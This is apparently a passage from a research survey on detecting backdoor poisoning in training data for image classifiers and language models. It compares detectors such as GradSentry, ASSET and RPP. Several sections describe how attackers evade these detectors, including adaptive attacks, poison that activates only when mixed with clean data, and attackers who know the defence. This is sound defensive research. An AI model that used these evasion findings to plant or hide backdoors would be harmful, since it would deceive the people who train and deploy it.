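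There may be a simpler explanation for the entropy gap. For a response of $T$ tokens, the output-layer gradient is

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^{\top},$$

where $h_t$ is the representation at position $t$, $p_t$ is the model's predicted probabilities, and $e_{y_t}$ marks the correct token. Each token adds one term, and each term has a single direction, so the gradient has at most $T$ nonzero singular values. A four-token answer therefore can't score above 0.5, and an answer needs at least seven tokens to reach 0.7.

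In all these tests, the poisoned response was the normal answer followed by the same phrase. Answers to factual questions are often only a few words long, so GradSentry may partly be detecting longer responses. This explanation assumes that the loss covers only the response, as is usual in fine-tuning. Repeating the test with clean and poisoned responses of equal length would show how much of the gap comes from the backdoor.

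The fixed phrase probably also helps GraCeFul, since identical words in the responses make the gradients similar. These results are strong for backdoors with a fixed response, but they don't show how well either filter would work if the responses varied.

The poison ratios are also fairly high. At 1%, WebQA contains 34 poisoned samples, and a false positive rate of 9% would mean flagging about 300 clean ones as well. Large fine-tuning datasets have around a million samples, so 250 poisoned ones would make up only 0.025%.

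### Lost safety behaviour

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) worked on a related problem at that scale. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if no sample looks harmful, and they wanted to find the samples responsible. The defender supplies examples of unsafe responses, and the method ranks training samples by how closely their gradients align with those of the examples.

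To make this affordable, they compute gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and shrink each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 table. They then approximate the table as the product of two short lists of numbers, $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity of two samples is

$$s(z_i, z_{\text{te}}) = \sum_{\ell} \big(u_\ell(z_{\text{te}})^{\top} u_\ell(z_i)\big)\big(v_\ell(z_{\text{te}})^{\top} v_\ell(z_i)\big),$$

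which is the gradient product of the two approximations. With a small model of 0.6 billion parameters, they processed all 939,343 samples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight graphics cards.

The first test of the method used models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. The method scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples by their similarity to the models' harmful answers, which had nothing to do with code. Guessing would rank a random insecure sample above a random secure one 50% of the time. The method did so 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% for a Qwen model.

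Next they removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most aligned with unsafe responses and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. The success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo, with little loss of ability on other tasks. Removing the 20% of samples that a language model judged worst by their content barely helped.

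Gradients can therefore link training data to behaviour that its text doesn't reveal. But a ranking that orders 60% or even 87% of pairs correctly is far too imprecise to pick out a few hundred samples in a million. Reddy and colleagues did not test a planted backdoor, and their method needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have. They suggest combining their fast gradients with existing detectors of poisoned samples.

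### What nobody has tested yet

All the detection results above are for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to test attacks, but they did not test detectors. The check by Seddik and colleagues cannot replace a detector, because it accepts poison in the declared data.

Computing time may not be the main obstacle to filtering pretraining data. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per piece of text, GradSentry would need about 900 to 2,200 hours on one graphics card to check the 155 million pieces in the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues. This estimate is optimistic because the pieces are much longer than a question and its answer, but a company could divide the work among many cards.

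It is less certain that the trace exists in pretraining data at all. GraCeFul and GradSentry start from a model that has already learned language and compare samples that share one simple format. Web text is far more varied, and unusual clean documents could easily outnumber 250 poisoned ones. Zhao and colleagues leave pretraining to future work.

There also seems to be no published test of ASSET or of a loss-trajectory detector on a large generative model, even for fine-tuning. The closest results are for ASSET, Telltale and SEEP on text classifiers. Both approaches could feasibly be tested on fine-tuning. BaDLoss and Telltale could record the loss of each response over several epochs, though the three epochs that Wu and colleagues used would give very short trajectories. ASSET would need a version of its variance loss for whole token sequences, and its results on unlabelled images suggest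 that the lack of classes needn't rule it out.

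## Can an attacker suppress the traces?

An attacker who knows exactly how a detector works can hide much of the poison from it. In several published tests, though, the hidden poison produced a much weaker backdoor. Nobody has proved that every backdoor leaves a trace a defender can find, and the theoretical arguments conflict because they start from different assumptions about clean data.

### Why a perfect detector should exist

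Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector exists for every attack of this kind. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Poisoning turns a sample into something that never occurs in clean data, so the distributions of clean and poisoned samples don't overlap.
2. Total variation distance measures how much two distributions $P$ and $Q$ differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. Here it is 1.
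3. Le Cam's bound, a classic result in statistics, gives the lowest error rate that any detector can reach when half the samples come from each distribution:
$$\text{lowest error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \|P - Q\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\big)$$
4. At a distance of 1 the lowest error is 0, so some detector makes no mistakes.

At a distance of 0.9, even the best detector would be wrong 5% of the time. The conclusion therefore depends on the first step, which assumes most of what needs proving. An image of a plane with a grey speck and the label "bird" is very unlikely in clean data, but real datasets contain specks and wrong labels. The first step is harder to defend for a clean-label attack, where the label is right and the image has changed only slightly.

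Even if the distributions don't overlap, the bound doesn't show how to find the perfect detector. That detector flags whatever could never occur in clean data, so building it requires knowing exactly what could occur. ASSET has to learn this from a base set of 1,000 trusted images, and countless rules fit those images perfectly. One useless rule, which a large network can learn by memorising the base set, is to flag every image outside it. Pan and colleagues claim only that ASSET is an attempt to find the perfect detector.

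### When a trigger is just another feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data. Adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a model more likely to call it a deer, and a tennis ball has a similar effect on ImageNet models. Both work like triggers, although nobody poisoned the data. Khaddaj and colleagues also planted a backdoor with an everyday object as its trigger and left all the labels correct. A detector that flagged those images might also flag unpoisoned photographs in which an unusual object happens to appear with one class.

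Every detector relies on some assumption, and an attacker can try to violate it. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering need poisoned samples to have distinctive representations. Neural Cleanse needs the trigger to be small. Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL), another filter for training data, assumes that training on poisoned samples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones, but some clean-label poisoned samples do improve it.

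A trusted base set weakens this objection because it provides examples of clean data. If a speck appears in hundreds of suspect bird photographs and in none of the trusted ones, it probably isn't natural. But a small base set can miss rare natural features. Suppose a natural feature appears in 0.05% of clean images, which would be 25 images in CIFAR-10. A random base set of 1,000 images would contain no example of it about 61% of the time. Those 25 clean images would then share a feature absent from the trusted data, as 25 poisoned images would.

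### The strongest feature

Some assumption is unavoidable. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, because they can link this assumption to the attack's success.

A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as having cat ears or a grey pixel. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on images with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ of the training images have that feature. The output is higher the more clearly the model favours the image's label in the dataset. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

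$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

The formal assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other equally common feature in the dataset when a model trains on a fixed share of the poisoned samples.

For a backdoor to work, $g_\phi(0)$ must be low and $g_\phi(k)$, with all the poison present, must be high, so the curve must climb steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues add that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's. This argument is less convincing, because a defender still wants to remove a backdoor that works on half of all triggered inputs, even if another feature, such as antlers, would work better as a trigger.

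Their detector has four steps:

1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the suspect data.
2. For each image $z$, fit a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts a model's output on $z$ from the images $S'$ in its training half:
$$\mathbb{E}[f(z; S')] \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$
The weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much training on image $i$ raises the output on $z$.
3. Search for groups of images that support one another much more than other images support them. An exact search is infeasible, so the algorithm starts from 1,000 random groups of each size it considers and swaps images as long as the result improves.
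4. Score each image by how often it ends up in one of these groups, and remove the 10% with the highest scores.

This resembles the influence graph of Sun and colleagues, but it measures influence by actual retraining. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that the best group is exactly the poisoned set if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the datamodels are accurate enough. The proof covers an exact search for a group of known size, which the practical algorithm does not perform.

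The tests covered eight attack settings on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered test images correctly. After the clean-up, this rose to between 83% and 85%, within one percentage point of the accuracy on ordinary images, which itself fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. ISPL did slightly better in six of the eight settings, but in one of the other two it reached only 71% on triggered images. At a poison ratio of 1.5%, removing 10% of the data also discards at least 4,250 clean images.

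In one setting the assumption failed at first. Each model trained on half the dataset, which contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough to teach the backdoor so well that one more made no difference. The trigger's strength was therefore close to zero, and ranking the images by it put a poisoned image above a clean one only 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. When each model trained on 30% of the data instead, that figure rose to 99%. A defender who doesn't know the poison ratio can't tell which subset size falls on the steep part of the curve, and trying another size means training another 100,000 models.

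### Poison that needs clean data

The effect of a poisoned sample also depends on the clean data around it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned samples with almost no effect on their own can create a backdoor when combined with clean samples of the same kind.

Their main experiment used a harmless behaviour, answering in German. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 5,000 poisoned examples, all of them lists of numbers without a word of German. The model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt contained the trigger, and never if it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave 0%, so longer training was not the cause.

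The effect also appeared in other settings:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison alone | Poison with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misclassifying digits from classes without poison | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, so poison alone had little effect there either.

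Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the behaviour could belong to either. Regularisation favours the task, because that requires a smaller change to the model. Clean examples of the same task without the behaviour rule this out and leave only the trigger. The share of the behaviour that carries over to triggered prompts is then

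$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

for $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and $q$ is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$), 5,000 poisoned examples give an $L$ of 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The model reproduces the shape of most of the results, but it doesn't explain why a large enough amount of poison sometimes works without clean data.

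A company that tests each contributor's data separately could therefore train a model on a poisoned batch, see nothing wrong, and mix the batch with the data that activates it. Training on all sources but one, as Baracaldo and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the rest of the data stays in place. Detectors that run on the full dataset should also be less affected. In the digit experiment, the network nearly always gave the attacker's label to triggered digits from the poisoned classes, with or without the extra clean data. The clean data mainly changed whether the backdoor spread to other classes. This suggests the poisoned samples may still leave a trace in how the model fits them, but the experiments did not measure how well detectors work.

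When the researchers removed the trigger from all the German examples, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest standardising features that reveal a sample's source, such as templates or tags, before mixing data, but have not tested this as a defence. The language experiments covered only fine-tuning, on two small models.

### A detector with a guarantee

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, present a detector with mathematical guarantees. (They are a different group from the one that estimated influence from random subsets.) Like MeCa, Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP) assumes that disturbing a sample, here with random noise, changes the model's output less if the sample is poisoned. The defender trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, adds noise to each sample $J$ times, and averages the largest change in any class probability:

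$$\Delta P(x) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \big\| p(x) - p(x + \epsilon_j) \big\|_\infty$$

The defender scores $n$ trusted samples the same way and sets the threshold so that about a fraction $\alpha$ of them score at or below it. RPP flags every suspect sample that scores at or below this threshold.

One guarantee limits the FPR to $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$, or about 6% with the usual settings of $\alpha = 5\%$ and $n = 100$ trusted samples, provided the trusted samples are clean and come from the same distribution as the clean suspect samples. With those settings, Lin and colleagues measured FPRs between 1.2% and 31.2% on four image datasets, so this condition probably failed in some tests. One likely reason is that the preliminary model has trained on the suspect samples but not on the trusted ones. Models tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, so noise may change their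 outputs for clean suspect samples less, which would push some of those samples below the threshold.

The other guarantee concerns detection. According to the theorem, RPP is certain to flag a poisoned sample if the size of the trigger, $\|\delta\|_2$, satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}_t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The model gives the attacker's class a probability $p$ on the triggered sample, and assigns noisy copies of the untriggered sample to that class with a probability of at most $\bar{p}_t$. $\zeta$ is an upper bound on the triggered sample's score, which Lin and colleagues estimate with the detection threshold. The theorem assumes that noise always lowers the probability of the attacker's class. The method also needs a preliminary model that has already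 learned the backdoor.

The guarantee gets weaker as classes become more unequal in size. The threshold $\zeta$ was around 0.5 on balanced data but about 0.001 when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest, and a smaller $\zeta$ means that the trigger has to be larger for the guarantee to apply. The proof also seems to establish less than the theorem states. Its main steps give a lower bound on a triggered sample's score, but guaranteeing detection requires an upper bound that is no higher than the threshold. On this reading, the inequality is necessary for detection but not sufficient.

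RPP found between 84.5% and 100% of BadNets samples on the four datasets. Its clearest advantage was on unbalanced data, where other traces weakened even though the attacker did nothing to hide them. When the largest class in CIFAR-10 was 100 times the size of the smallest, RPP found between 52% and 100% of the poisoned samples in each of ten attacks. ASSET and Confusion Training never found more than 22%, and ABL never found more than 10%.

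The experimental set-up probably matters as well as the imbalance. Even when the largest class was only twice the size of the smallest, ASSET found 53.3% of the BadNets samples, compared with 99.5% in its developers' tests. Telltale has done well on moderately unbalanced data. On traffic signs with up to nine times as many images in one class as in another, Gao and colleagues measured a TPR of 99.2% and an FPR of 0.2% against a partial backdoor.

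### Attackers who know the defence

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET against an attacker with full knowledge of the procedure, the network designs, the dataset and the base set. This is a much stronger attacker than a dishonest contributor would usually be. In the table, the first column of results is for an attacker who ignores the defence, and all the others are for the attacker with full knowledge:

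| Attack | TPR, defence ignored | TPR | FPR | ASR, no defence | ASR after ASSET | ASR after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 60.6% | 1.5% | 93.1% | 58.3% | 3.2% |
| Blend | 100% | 98.1% | 0.5% | 83.7% | 8.4% | 0.5% |
| WaNet | 90.7% | 65.3% | 5.4% | 41.2% | 11.4% | 2.5% |
| ISSBA | 95.6% | 80.6% | 0.03% | 84.1% | 22.5% | 0.9% |
| LC (clean-label) | 96.2% | 41.4% | 37.3% | 95.6% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
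| SAA (clean-label) | 96.6% | 85.4% | 0.1% | 34.2% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 92.0% | 36.0% | 17.6% | 25.3% | 5.5% | 1.2% |

Hiding the poison weakened some attacks. Without any defence, the hidden version of Narcissus had an ASR of 25.3%, down from 99.7% for the ordinary version, and WaNet's fell from 99.4% to 41.2%. This supports the idea that an attacker has to trade strength for concealment. BadNets is the exception, because hiding it barely weakened the backdoor. ASSET missed nearly 1,000 of its 2,500 poisoned images, and the backdoor still worked on 58.3% of triggered images after the clean-up.

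The last column gives results for a model that also unlearns the flagged samples, much as ABL does. Unlearning brought every ASR down to 3.2% or less. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 to 5.1 percentage points in six cases. In the seventh, LC, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 71.2%. ASSET had wrongly flagged more than a third of the clean images there, so the model unlearned those as well.

Pan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the procedure and the data but not the network designs. ASSET found 83.4% to 100% of the poison, and the ASR after retraining was below 9% for every attack. The FPR was below 5% for every attack except SAA, for which the paper reports 47.1%. That figure may be a misprint, since the retrained model had the same accuracy, 91.1%, as a model trained on all the data.

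They conclude that a defender should keep the network designs secret, which is fairly easy because nobody else needs the detector. But they tested only one mismatch between the attacker's network and the defender's, and only one way of evading ASSET. An attacker with a better method might do more damage at either level of knowledge.

Other attackers aim at a general assumption instead of a single detector. The attacks Adaptive-patch and Adaptive-blend keep the representations of poisoned samples close to those of clean ones. Lin and colleagues ran them on slightly unbalanced CIFAR-10 data, along with two ordinary attacks that have similar triggers. These are the TPRs:

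| Detector | BadNets | Adaptive-patch | Blend | Adaptive-blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 55.6% | 11.7% | 57.9% | 16.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 56.1% | 20.7% | 42.7% | 21.3% |
| ABL | 23.6% | 12.1% | 36.2% | 10.3% |
| ASSET | 53.3% | 32.9% | 55.1% | 65.9% |
| Confusion Training | 75.1% | 68.7% | 84.3% | 77.2% |
| RPP | 96.7% | 87.4% | 89.5% | 86.7% |

The two detectors that search for outliers among the representations lost at least half their TPR. Confusion Training lost only about seven points, as expected, since it needs the model to learn the backdoor but doesn't need the representations to separate. ASSET's results are hard to interpret, because it detected a larger share of the poisoned images under Adaptive-blend than under ordinary Blend and wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the clean images in all four tests. Telltale's loss trajectories seem to hold up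 well, since its TPR was only slightly lower than usual in Gao and colleagues' own test of an attack that blends in with clean data.

Lin and colleagues also tested RPP against two attackers who knew its scoring rule. On balanced data, it found 99.7% of the poison from one and 90.0% from the other, while wrongly flagging 15.9% and 6.8% of clean samples. On the most unbalanced data, it found only 46.5% and 59.7% of the poison. RPP's threshold depends on trusted samples, and tampering with those would be a more direct way to defeat it, but neither attacker could do so.

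### Quiet in one place, loud in another

An attack that hides from one measurement may still be obvious to another. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured how visible ten attacks were in three places: the images themselves (input), the network's learned representations (feature) and its internal channels and weights (parameter). They used four image datasets and three network designs. No family of attacks was the least visible in all three:

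| Type of attack | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch or blended trigger | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Trigger that is hard to see | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Adaptive | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Clean-label | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Attacker controls training or the model | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

At a poison ratio of 0.3% on CIFAR-10, the Narcissus attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.9%, and its poisoned samples formed no separate cluster. Their silhouette score was −0.007, on a scale where well-separated clusters score near 1 and overlapping ones near 0. However, its trigger was among the most visible in the images. WaNet's trigger barely changed the images, but its poisoned samples were easier to separate, with a silhouette score of 0.38.

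Some attacks that look well hidden don't work. At the same poison ratio, Adaptive-patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 but below 1% on Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette. A backdoor that the model never learned leaves few traces, so Tajalli and colleagues recommend always reporting visibility together with the ASR.

These results support combining detectors that rely on different traces, but they don't show that a combination would catch every attack. Many of the measurements require knowledge that a defender lacks. For example, measuring how much a trigger changes an image requires the original image, and computing the silhouette score requires knowing which samples are poisoned. A trigger can also be more visible at test time than in the training data. Narcissus changed its poisoned training images only about a third as much as its triggered test images. Most of these attacks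 aim to hide in only one place, so the absence of an attack that hides everywhere may partly reflect how few people have tried to build one.

Combining detectors also increases false alarms. If a defender discards every sample that any of three detectors flags, and each has an FPR of 1%, the combined FPR can be as high as 3%, or almost 1,500 clean images in a dataset of 50,000 with 500 poisoned. Requiring two of the three to agree would reduce the false alarms, but an attacker would then need to evade only two of them. Defenders might do better to use the parameter measurements to decide whether to filter at all. These measurements describe a whole model and can't pick out individual samples, but if they reliably showed that a model had no backdoor, a defender could leave a clean dataset unfiltered and avoid the 37% loss that Gao and colleagues measured for ASSET.
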